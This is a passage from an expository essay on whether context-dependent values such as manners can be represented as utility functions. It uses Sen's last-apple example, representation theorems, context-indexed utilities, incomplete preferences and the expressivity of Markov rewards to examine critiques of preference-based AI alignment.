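# Writing context-dependent values as utility functions: what it shows and what it leaves out

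## The claim that any value can be written as a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option open to a person or machine, such that the person or machine always chooses an option with the highest number. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe choice. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, use them to represent what people want. Some values seem hard to represent this way because they depend on context. Whether a remark is polite, or a disclosure breaches privacy, depends on who is speaking to whom and under which norms, so the same act can be fine on one occasion and wrong on another. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a utility function can represent such values, and about how much it would matter if one could.

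An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows the difficulty in miniature. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote it at length. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but to take the last one would be bad manners, and she takes nothing. Had the basket held two apples, she would have taken one. Write x for taking nothing, y for taking the first apple and z for taking the other one. Her choices are then

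C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

The set in round brackets is the menu, meaning the options available in one choice. C is her choice function, a rule that gives, for every menu, the option she chooses. Now suppose that some utility function u lies behind both choices:

- She takes x and leaves y on the first menu, so u(x) > u(y).
- She takes y and leaves x on the second menu, so u(y) > u(x).

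No numbers satisfy both lines, so no single ranking of x, y and z yields her behavior. She violates contraction consistency, which Sen labeled condition α. It requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. Bossert and Suzumura note that the same two choices also violate the weak and strong axioms of revealed preference and Arrow's axiom of choice consistency, which are the other usual tests.

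The others at the table wouldn't think the guest confused, because they know the rule against taking the last apple. Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. As with the apples, an added option reverses the choice between the other two. But the offer of cocaine changes the guest's view of what sort of house she would be having tea in, and Bossert and Suzumura treat this as ordinary uncertainty about consequences. She learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of a second, which changes only how the rule applies. The apples are therefore a cleaner test of whether utility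 functions can represent norms.

### Thick concepts and changing verdicts

The guest, in Sen's telling, decides to behave "decently". Decent is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams in 1985 and gives selfish, cruel and tactful among its examples. Good, bad, right and wrong are thin concepts. Calling an act bad condemns it but hardly describes it. Calling it selfish also means that the agent gave herself a certain priority over others, and an act without that feature isn't selfish, however bad it is.

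Thickness is different from context-dependence, though the two are easily confused. A value is contextual if its evaluation of the same act changes with the situation, the roles of those involved or the norms in force. Politeness is both thick and contextual. A taste for soup in winter and salad in summer is contextual but not thick, and it raises the same formal problem as the apples if one insists on a single ranking of soup and salad. The apple case therefore establishes a problem about context. Thickness adds a further worry, pressed by the philosopher John McDowell, that nobody without some grasp of the evaluation can use a neutral description to pick out all and only the lewd acts, or the polite ones.

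### What the representation theorems require

Much of the support for the idea that values ought to fit into utility functions comes from representation theorems. A representation theorem proves that if preferences or choices meet stated conditions, they can be described as maximizing a utility function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the simplest result, which concerns a finite set of options. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she regards at least one as no worse than the other. They are transitive if, whenever she regards B as at least as good as A and C as at least as good as B, she also regards C as at least as good as A. A utility function that represents her preferences exists exactly when they are complete and transitive, because the options can then be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed, and the ranks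 can be numbered. The numbers represent only the order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300.

To get numbers that also measure how far apart the options lie, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) brought in lotteries. Say that someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, and we fix Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist, and that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, if her preferences meet four conditions:

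- *Completeness*: she can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: her rankings do not run in circles.
- *Continuity*: her preferences shift smoothly as the probabilities shift, with no sudden jumps.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third outcome C.

Both theorems show what follows if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, but not whether anyone's preferences meet them. They also imply that some preferences can't be represented by a utility function. The forum essay *there are no coherence theorems* stresses that the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is an "if and only if", so an agent who violates any of the four conditions has no utility function whose expected value she maximizes. The dinner guest's choices can't be represented by a utility function over x, y and z even without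 lotteries, because no complete and transitive ranking of the three puts her choice at the top of each menu.

The theorems start from preferences, but the apple story describes choices, so applying the theorems to it requires assuming that the guest picks whatever she ranks highest. Someone could deny this and say that she prefers the apple to nothing on both occasions, but that on one of them manners stop her from acting on the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that helps to explain choice, while the "revealed preference" tradition in economics identifies preference with choice or the disposition to choose. Completeness follows automatically on the economists' view, since the guest has to do something, but it can fail if preferences are judgments, since she may not have made up her mind.

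### Claim, reply and rejoinder

The approach that critics of preference-based alignment object to is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximization openly or implicitly, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Only 3% offered "thick" descriptions, an anthropological term for descriptions that keep a value in its social setting. The 3% figure is unreliable, because pairs of annotators agreed on whether a description was thin or thick only about half the time. The 87% figure is more reliable, but it partly reflects how the papers were chosen. Smart and colleagues drew them from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have titles that mention learning from human preferences or feedback.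 In that method, people compare outputs, a model learns a score from the comparisons, and developers train the system to score high, so the method itself involves utility maximization.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against this practice on philosophical grounds. It describes a preference as a thin notion, because it orders two options without recording why one comes first. Utility functions leave out the reasons too. People's reasons for acting involve thick concepts like helpfulness, honesty and novelty, which take work to apply. Judging whether an act helped somebody requires estimating what that person was trying to do and whether the act served it, and judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knew. Someone who sees only the resulting ranking doesn't see these reasons and judgments,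 and so would struggle to predict how the person would rank a new option.

They also question completeness. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not regard the two as equally good. A utility function cannot express this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

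Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) return to this theme in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin worked on both papers, so the second is not quite independent support. They accept that preference models can "technically" model social phenomena through preferences about other people, strategies that depend on norms, or utility functions that depend on roles, but they object that this captures the behavior without its meaning. In some places, for example, to bow in greeting is to show respect. A modeler who explains the bow by adding a private reward for bowing will predict the behavior but leave out the fact that it shows respect.

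Edelman and colleagues raise their objection about size when discussing a different topic, how values are justified. Someone might value honesty because it enables trust, or look after her health in order to be there for her children. They hold that utility functions can't include such reasons without "impractically large state spaces", meaning that the description of every possible situation would have to include the reasons as well. Even twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation give over a million combinations. But if the problem is the size of the representation, then the representation still exists.

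In one place they go further and write that some norm-driven decisions "cannot be represented as individual preference optimization at all". They have in mind, among others, people who decide whether to vote by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do. Whether the claim holds depends on what "individual" means. A utility function that may count only benefits to the voter can't represent her choices, but one that may count anything, including whether her act accords with a rule she could wish everyone to follow, can represent them as well as anyone else's.

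The general reply depends on that permissiveness. It is that some utility function will fit every verdict if we describe the context finely enough or let each context have its own utilities. The ideas behind it are older than these critiques and come from people with different purposes. In an economist's version, Bossert and Suzumura list the pairs of menu and option that a norm forbids, then require only that a preference relation explain the person's choices among the remaining options. They argue that this makes external norms compatible with the standard theory of rational choice. Their version claims less than the general reply because it keeps the norm outside the ranking, as a constraint on it. They place almost no restriction on which norms can be listed, but add that they do not regard every such list as desirable.

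Among decision theorists, the philosopher John Broome comes closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view in connection with an argument against transitivity, in which a buyer compares cars by speed, safety or beauty depending on which pair is in front of her. Broome would reply that either the context affects how the buyer perceives the car, in which case the description of the option should reflect this, or it makes no difference to the option. Transitivity survives in both cases. If context affects how Sen's guest perceives the apple, then the last apple is a different option from an apple with another beside it, and her two choices no longer conflict.

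The boldest statement of this claim comes from AI safety forums. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarizes an observation by the researcher Rohin Shah, which others had made before him, that any behavior, even that of a creature that only twitches, is consistent with maximizing expected utility for some utility function. Shah wanted to show how little we can infer from the coherence theorems about what advanced AI systems will do. He was not arguing that utility functions are a good way to represent human values.

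If any value can be written as a utility function, then showing that a particular value can be written as one tells us little about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Shah and others for the point that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a utility maximizer, and they call utility functions "more expressive, but insufficiently constrained". Consider a guest who never takes the last apple, one who always does, and one who does so on Tuesdays. If each of them has a utility function, then the fact that a guest has one tells us nothing about manners. It also doesn't help anyone who has to learn the value or apply it in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the extreme case of writing a person's preferences as a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe. Such a list could express nearly anything, but would give "little to no action guidance in novel choice situations".

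Much of the dispute depends on which claim the critics are making. The reply refutes the claim that no utility function can reproduce the verdicts of a contextual value, wherever there is a verdict to reproduce. The hard choice about emigrating remains an exception if the function is meant to represent the person's judgments and not merely what they end up doing. The reply does not answer the claim that a function which reproduces the verdicts may still omit the reasons for them or be no help in predicting the next one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly make this second claim, as do Edelman and colleagues, apart from their one sentence about individual preference.

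As long as the options stay fixed, the theorems rule out many patterns of choice. If there are three options and a person picks exactly one from every menu of two or three, she can do so in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only 6 of these come from a ranking, one for each order of the three options. With four options, rankings produce 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns. The choices of Sen's guest are among those ruled out. If utility can depend on the menu as well as on the option, every one of the 20,736 patterns has a utility function, whether or not it reflects a value.

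## Writing a context-dependent value as a utility function

There are two standard ways to write the dinner guest's manners as a utility function. A modeler can split the options into finer ones until the guest's choices stop conflicting, or keep the options and let their utilities vary with the context. Both are easy to apply to the apple example, where she takes nothing (x) when the basket holds one apple (y), but takes y when it also holds a second apple (z).

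### Splitting the options

Redescription means counting one option as two when the context differs. The modeler splits y into "the last apple", available only from the one-apple basket, and "the first of two apples", available only from the two-apple basket. The option z becomes "the other of two apples". These numbers then fit:

- the last apple: 0
- nothing: 1
- the other of two apples: 2
- the first of two apples: 3

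When the basket holds one apple, the guest compares utilities of 1 and 0 and takes nothing. When it holds two, she compares utilities of 1, 3 and 2 and takes the first apple.

Her choices no longer violate contraction consistency, but only because the condition no longer applies to them. It compares choices from a menu with choices from a smaller menu made by removing options. Removing options from the two-apple menu can't produce the one-apple menu, because the two-apple menu doesn't include "the last apple", so the condition holds vacuously. Both menus still include the option "nothing", but a modeler could split that too, since leaving the last apple for someone else is arguably a different act from leaving two apples. The menus would then share no options.

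Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, defends redescription against another of Sen's examples, a diner who always picks the next-to-largest piece of cake. Offered a small and a medium piece, he takes the small one. When a large piece is added, he takes the medium one. Neumann argues that such cases look inconsistent only because the descriptions omit features crucial to the choice. The medium piece is the largest on the first plate and the second-largest on the second. A function that gives 1 to the second-largest piece and 0 to any other fits both choices, and it will fit his choice from the next plate too. Neumann limits descriptions to the non-normative features the diner needs to apply his rule, so "second-largest" is allowed and "the polite piece" is not. He also concedes that the resulting notion of consistency is "less aggressive" than the one Sen attacked.

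Bossert and Suzumura redescribe the options in Sen's tea invitation but keep the original options for the apples. Their norm forbids only taking the first apple, y, from the one-apple basket. If taking nothing has utility 0, the other apple 1 and the first apple 2, the guest takes nothing from the one-apple basket, because the norm leaves her no other option, and takes the first apple from the two-apple basket. On this version she wants the last apple but gives it up, whereas the redescribed function ranks the last apple below taking nothing. Both versions predict the same choices, so her behavior can't show which is true of her.

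### Indexing the numbers to the context

The other construction uses a context-conditioned utility u(x, c), which depends on the option x and the context c of the choice. Let u(x, c) be 1 if x is the option chosen in c, and 0 if x is any other option available in c. In the guest's case, the context is the menu. At the one-apple basket, "nothing" gets 1 and the apple gets 0. At the two-apple basket, the first apple gets 1, and the other apple and "nothing" get 0.

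This works for every choice function that picks exactly one option in each context, and the proof takes three lines:

1. Take any context c, and let a be the option chosen in it.
2. By construction, u(a, c) = 1, and u(b, c) = 0 for every other available option b.
3. So a, and only a, has the highest number in c. Since c could be any context, the function gives the right choice in all of them.

The proof does not rely on comparisons between contexts, so no pattern of choices across contexts can refute it. The resulting utility function is a lookup table with a separate, unconnected entry for each context.

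If several options are equally acceptable in a context, the modeler can give each of them a 1. A refusal to choose is harder to represent. Bossert and Suzumura discuss an example of Sen's in which a government outlaws every newspaper except its own. A reader who might have bought the government's paper when others were on sale now boycotts it. If the menu contains only that paper, she chooses nothing, but any utility function ranks the only option on a menu as the best one there. The construction can represent her refusal only if the modeler adds "buy no paper" to the menu.

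Redescription and indexing translate into each other. A redescription attaches a label d(x, c) to each option in each context, such as "the last apple" for y at the one-apple basket. If v is a utility function over the labels, then u(x, c) = v(d(x, c)) is a context-conditioned utility that yields the same choices. To go the other way, let the label consist of the option together with its context, so that "y at the one-apple basket" is one option and "y at the two-apple basket" is another. The two constructions give the apple case these numbers:

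| Basket | Act | Redescribed option | Utility by redescription | Utility by indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | take nothing | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One apple | take the apple | the last apple | 0 | 0 |
| Two apples | take nothing | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Two apples | take the first | the first of two apples | 3 | 1 |
| Two apples | take the other | the other of two apples | 2 | 0 |

The columns differ in how they treat taking nothing. The redescribed function must give it the same number at both baskets because its label is the same. The indexed function gives it 1 at the first basket and 0 at the second, so it corresponds to a finer redescription in which leaving the last apple and leaving two apples are different acts. Redescription is therefore indexing with the constraint that acts with the same label get the same number. The constraint is weaker the more freely the modeler adds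 new labels.

Bossert and Suzumura also give a version without numbers, suggested by a referee. It ranks pairs of an option and a menu by how well choosing that option from that menu conforms to the norm. Choosing x from one menu can therefore be compared with choosing y from another, but such comparisons between menus can't be inferred from the guest's choices at the table.

### What the choices leave undetermined

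In the indexed function, the 1s come from the guest's behavior and the 0s are filler. Her choice at the two-apple basket shows that she prefers the first apple to either alternative, but not which alternative she would choose second. A single choice from a menu of ten options leaves 362,880 possible orders for the other nine, even without ties. An observer would ordinarily find her second choice by removing the first and watching her choose again, but this changes the menu. If the menu is part of the context, the new observation belongs to a new context with its own numbers.

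If context is defined more coarsely, so that only the number of apples in the basket counts, an experimenter can offer the guest various options and gambles at one basket without changing the context. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method then applies within each context. For example, a guest with a knife can also take half of the last apple. If she is indifferent between taking half and a gamble with a 60% chance of taking nothing and a 40% chance of taking the whole apple, her utilities at the one-apple basket are 1 for nothing, 0.6 for half and 0 for the whole. At the two-apple basket, similar gambles might give utilities of 1 for the first apple, 0.8 for the second, which is slightly bruised, and 0 for nothing.

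These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of zero and unit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the standard result that preferences over gambles determine a utility function only up to a change from u to au + b, where a is positive. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) concludes from this that a utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself, and that two functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences. For a context-conditioned utility, the zero and unit can be chosen separately in each context. Replacing u(x, c) with a(c)·u(x, c) + b(c), where a(c) is positive, changes no choice within any context.

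Multiplying the one-apple numbers by 100 and adding 7 gives 107 for taking nothing, 67 for half the apple and 7 for the whole apple. On the original numbers, taking the last apple was 1 worse for the guest than taking nothing, the same difference as between going without and taking an apple when there were two. On the new numbers, the difference at the one-apple basket is a hundred times as large as the one at the two-apple basket. Her choices at the two baskets fit both versions equally well. With fifty contexts there are a hundred such free numbers, a multiplier and an added constant for each context, and only two of them reflect the harmless choice of an overall zero and unit.

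An option with the same utility in two contexts would limit the freedom to choose a separate zero and unit for each. If "nothing" has the same utility at both baskets, it can serve as a common zero, but the units can still differ. A second shared option would fix the units too. For example, if both baskets also held grapes, which no rule of manners covers, a grape might be worth the same to her at either dinner. The modeler has to assume that these utilities are equal, because neither set of choices reveals it.

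Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, faces the same difficulty when preferences depend on what has happened so far. Someone's preferences after each possible history do not by themselves allow comparisons across histories. Haskell therefore starts with a richer ranking of pairs, each consisting of a history and a plan for what comes next. This ranking lets us compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

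The equivalent for the guest would be a ranking of evenings, in which she compares leaving the last apple at one house with taking one of two at another. An observer might try to learn this ranking by watching which invitations she accepts. But choosing between invitations is itself a context, and if utility may depend on context, the utilities behind that choice may differ from her utilities at the table. The observer also has to assume that they match. The missing comparisons do no harm as long as each context is considered separately, but they matter when a system adds up utilities from different contexts.

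### When one number per option is not enough

The indexing proof needs only a choice in every context, but the completeness condition matters again if the numbers are also to represent a person's judgments. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, tests this condition on a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis (A) and staying home with his mother (B). The student thinks neither option is better. Wang uses the "small improvement test" to check whether he thinks they are equally good. Let A+ be joining with slightly better prospects of contributing to the fight, so that he prefers A+ to A. If he thought A and B equally good, he would also have to prefer A+ to B, so if he has no preference between A+ and B, he does not think A and B equally good.

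A utility function cannot represent this pattern. Neither A nor B is better, so u(A) would have to equal u(B). Then u(A+) > u(A) implies u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts his judgment. A finer description of the situation doesn't help, because he faces both options in the same situation.

Indexing utilities to the menu avoids the contradiction, though in a roundabout way. Both options get 1 when the menu is A and B, and again when it is A+ and B. When the menu is A+ and A, A+ gets 1 and A gets 0. These numbers correctly identify the options the student finds acceptable on each menu. But A and B would also get equal numbers if he thought them equally good, and the difference between that case and his appears only in the pattern across menus.

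Wang calls options like the student's incommensurable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* mentions authors who reserve the word for options that people can rank but not measure on a common scale. An ordinary utility function can represent options of that sort, since it requires only a ranking. On a minority view, which Wang rejects without arguing against it, hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. If that is right, the student's preferences are complete and he doesn't know his own utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

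A defender of utility functions can respond by using several of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that preferences over lotteries which meet the standard conditions apart from completeness have a representation by a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set agrees that it is. Two functions are enough for the student:

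| | A (join) | A+ (join, better prospects) | B (stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Second function | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so he prefers A+. They rank A and B differently, and also A+ and B, so he has no preference in either case. Each function would assign equal numbers to options he considers equally good. The modeler can also use a separate set of functions for each context. Using a set is a good answer to the objection that utility theory can't represent hard choices, but it gives up the claim that a single utility function can represent any value. It also loses part of what made the single function useful, because the set doesn't determine a choice when its functions rank the options differently.

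Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers that loss the biggest difficulty with incomplete objectives. An AI system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie, but none of these is ideal. Eckersley still favors objectives that leave room for uncertainty in high-stakes decisions. When people can't say which of two actions is better, existing methods treat this as a lack of information or a judgment that the actions are about equally good. Eckersley thinks people are sometimes "torn" between aims they can't trade off.

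Eckersley supports this with results from population ethics, where plausible principles can rank outcomes in a circle. In a simple case, they require outcome 2 to be at least as good as outcome 1, outcome 3 to be at least as good as outcome 2, and outcome 1 to be better than outcome 3. No ranking satisfies all three requirements. Declaring outcomes 1 and 3 incomparable doesn't break the circle, because the first two requirements already imply that outcome 3 is at least as good as outcome 1. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in any such circle must become uncertain.

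The philosopher Ruth Chang would not accept a set of utilities as the whole answer. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that the options in a hard choice are often "on a par", which means they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She thinks this relation rules out tossing a coin, and the person should commit to one option, whereas a coin toss isn't ruled out in this way if the options are incomparable or we are uncertain about them. A set of utilities that disagree looks the same in either case. Cherwell's profile *Ruth Chang* (2026) describes forcing a ranking on options that are on a par as "a kind of value distortion", and reports her proposal that AI systems learn to recognize such choices and pass them to people. Wang is less strict about tossing a coin, which seems unfitting for Sartre's student but fine for someone who can't decide between a holiday in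 Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

Keeping the values separate doesn't identify the hard choices either. Some AI systems list the options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Wang points out that a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges can both be on that list, whether the consumer is indifferent between them or torn. If cake is one of the objectives, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the list too, though nobody finds that choice hard.

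A person with complete preferences can also fail to fit a single utility function, by treating a norm as absolute. For example, a doctor might prefer a dull evening to a pleasant one that carries any risk of betraying a patient's confidence. If the pleasant evening is worth 3, the dull one 1 and the betrayal minus a million, then with a one-in-a-million chance of betrayal the pleasant evening still averages almost exactly 2, which beats 1. With a larger penalty, the same thing happens at a smaller chance of betrayal. The doctor's preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences can be represented by a pair of numbers for each option, where the second number matters only when the first ones are equal. The indexed function can still reproduce the doctor's choices if every gamble is treated as a separate option, but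 its numbers are then no longer averages over outcomes.

### Rewards added up step by step

The choices discussed so far have been separate from one another. In reinforcement learning, a system acts many times in a row, gets a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximize the total, usually with less weight on later rewards. The reward is normally Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. A total of such rewards cannot represent some values that a utility function over whole histories can.

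Suppose that the basket goes around the table twice, and that good manners require the guest to take exactly one apple over the evening. She may take it on either pass. Write r1 for the rewards on the first pass and r2 for those on the second, and assume that the state records only which pass it is. The totals for the four possible evenings are:

- take, then leave: r1(take) + r2(leave)
- leave, then take: r1(leave) + r2(take)
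- take twice: r1(take) + r2(take)
- leave twice: r1(leave) + r2(leave)

The first two totals have the same sum as the last two, so the two polite evenings can't both score higher than both rude ones, whatever the rewards. The argument still holds if the second pass gets less weight.

This retells an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which a system has to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They also give the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, where the state records the system's position but not its last move. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each state), as an ordering of policies, or as an ordering of sequences of states and actions. For each of these three definitions, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

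They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, so the failures are not confined to specially built examples. But real norms aren't random sets of policies, so we can't tell from this how often norms about manners or privacy would fail in the same way.

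A different problem arises under a milder norm that lets the guest take at most one apple, so that only taking two is rude. Abel and colleagues show that, in a case of this form, no Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies tie for best while the fourth does worse. A Markov reward can rank all three above the fourth, for instance by giving 1 for leaving the apple and 0 for taking it, but then leaving it twice scores 2 and taking one apple scores 1. Any Markov reward that ranks taking two last must favor leaving the apple on each pass, so it gives the guest an incentive to take none even though the norm permits one.

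The difficulty disappears if the modeler wants only one pattern of behavior. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 for any action the desired policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This is the sequential version of the indexing construction. It can make the guest take an apple on the first pass and none on the second, but only by penalizing her for doing the reverse, which is equally polite.

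Representing the norm itself requires a state that includes some of the past. In the two-pass example, the reward can depend on whether the guest already has an apple. Taking a first apple earns 1, taking a second earns −1 and leaving earns 0. Both polite evenings now total 1 and both rude ones total 0. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a history-dependent reward can always represent preferences over histories that meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history apart from a constant. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened, and a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

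For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must meet a fifth condition as well. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. A first step can shrink the difference between two continuations or abolish it, but cannot reverse it. The exactly-one-apple rule does reverse it. Taking an apple is better than leaving it if the guest has none, and worse if she has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about promises, where a reward can favor keeping one's word only if the state records that one gave it.

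Reward machines are a common way to add the missing memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, and it gives rewards as specified events move it from one state to another. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a reward that depends on the past can become Markov once the machine's state is included in the environment's state. The guest's machine needs three internal states, for no apples taken, one, and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 for moving from none to one, −1 for moving from one to more than one, and 0 for staying in the same state.

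Someone still has to decide what the machine should record. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Haskell derives this from the preferences themselves. Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same physical situation, if the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if both of these remain true after any further step common to both histories. Under Haskell's conditions, this gives the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation. So the guest's machine doesn't need to record on which pass she took her apple. With other preferences, there may be no two interchangeable histories, and the memory then has to keep every history separate.

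Memory of the past doesn't cover every kind of context. Abel and colleagues also consider several environments that have the same states and actions but differ in where the actions lead. They prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward function in each environment but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the system will operate may therefore be unable to write its reward in advance. The designer could give every environment its own reward function, but each would again have its own unit.

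## Testing whether the utility function rules anything out

A utility function that may depend on context can fit any choice function, so finding one that fits the dinner guest's choices is no evidence about her manners. To get evidence, a modeler has to identify which choices the function could not have fitted. When there are only a few options, the modeler can count those choices.

### Counting the patterns

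If the guest picks exactly one option from every menu, the number of possible choice functions is the product of the menu sizes, because her pick from one menu doesn't limit her pick from another. Four options form six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 possible choice functions.

There are far fewer strict rankings. Each produces a different choice function, because any two rankings order some pair of options differently and so lead to different choices from that pair.

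| Options | Choice functions | Fitted by a ranking | Fitted if utility may depend on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 20,736 |
| 5 | about 310 billion | 120 | about 310 billion |

These counts assume that we observe the guest's choice from every menu. Sen's story covers only two menus, the pair {x, y} and the triple {x, y, z}, which allow 2 × 3 = 6 patterns of choice. A ranking rules out only two of these patterns, and Sen's guest shows one of them: choosing x from the pair and y from the triple, or choosing y from the pair and x from the triple.

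A redescribed utility function can fit the guest's choices and still rule out most other patterns of choice. Suppose she meets ten baskets, holding one apple, two apples and so on up to ten, and at each she either takes an apple or takes nothing. Suppose also that she is never indifferent between the two. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" allows two of these, always taking and never taking. A lookup table with an entry for each basket allows all 1,024. A utility function over three labels, "the last apple", "an apple with others left" and "nothing", allows four, because it determines only whether she takes a last apple and whether she takes any other. The polite guest's pattern is one of the four. The function rules out the other 1,020, including taking apples only from baskets that hold an even number.

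If the modeler splits "an apple with others left" into apples from even baskets and apples from odd ones, the function allows eight patterns, including that guest's. Each further split doubles the number, until every basket has its own label and the function excludes no pattern. Broome recognized that the consistency conditions would rule nothing out if any difference could justify a new label.

### Counting rankings

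If no single ranking fits someone's choices, two or three might, each covering some of the menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look for the smallest set of rankings in which at least one ranking for each menu places the chosen option above the others on that menu. They regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. One ranking is enough exactly when the choices satisfy contraction consistency, the condition the guest violates.

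With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. Let b be an option she does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options a, we include a ranking with a first and b second. If she chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a first explains that choice. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing some option, and the ranking with that option first puts b above everything else on the menu.

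Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. Someone who chooses arbitrarily among many options will almost certainly need the maximum, so needing only two or three is informative. But the apple case has only three options, and two rankings fit all 24 choice functions, so we learn nothing about the guest from the fact that two rankings fit her choices.

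The number of rankings needed also depends on details that a verbal description can hide, so two people with the same two motives can need different numbers. Suppose one person picks the most moral option unless it would leave her too badly off, in which case she picks the most selfish one. She typically needs two rankings. Another person turns selfish only when even the most moral option falls below some moral standard. One ranking is enough for her, with the options that meet the standard at the top, ordered by how moral they are, and all the others below, ordered by how well they serve her.

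The number of rankings can be a very poor measure of arbitrariness. The diner who always takes the second-largest piece of cake needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, where N is the number of options. That is four rankings for 16 pieces and ten for 1,000. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale needs more than N − 6√N rankings. With 10,000 candidates, that is over 9,400, close to the maximum of 9,999, even though the rule takes one sentence to state. A single redescription of the options, as "second-largest" or "median", captures either rule.

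The count also excludes the complexity of deciding which ranking applies to which menu. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, and there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to assign one of two rankings to each menu. That assignment could itself be a lookup table. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude, and say that a two-ranking explanation is appealing partly because it is simple to describe when each ranking applies.

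### Measuring how much a model excludes

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory by the fraction of possible data sets it fits exactly. That fraction is 6/24 for a single ranking of three options and 1 for a lookup table. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2026), point out a weakness of this measure. Suppose the data consist of two numbers between 0 and 1. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the possible pairs into a chessboard and allows only those on black squares. Each model fits half of the possible data sets exactly, but the chessboard model hardly restricts the data, because any data set it excludes is close to one it allows.

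Their own measure uses approximate fit. They generate random data sets that respect some background assumptions, find the model's best fit to each, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline:

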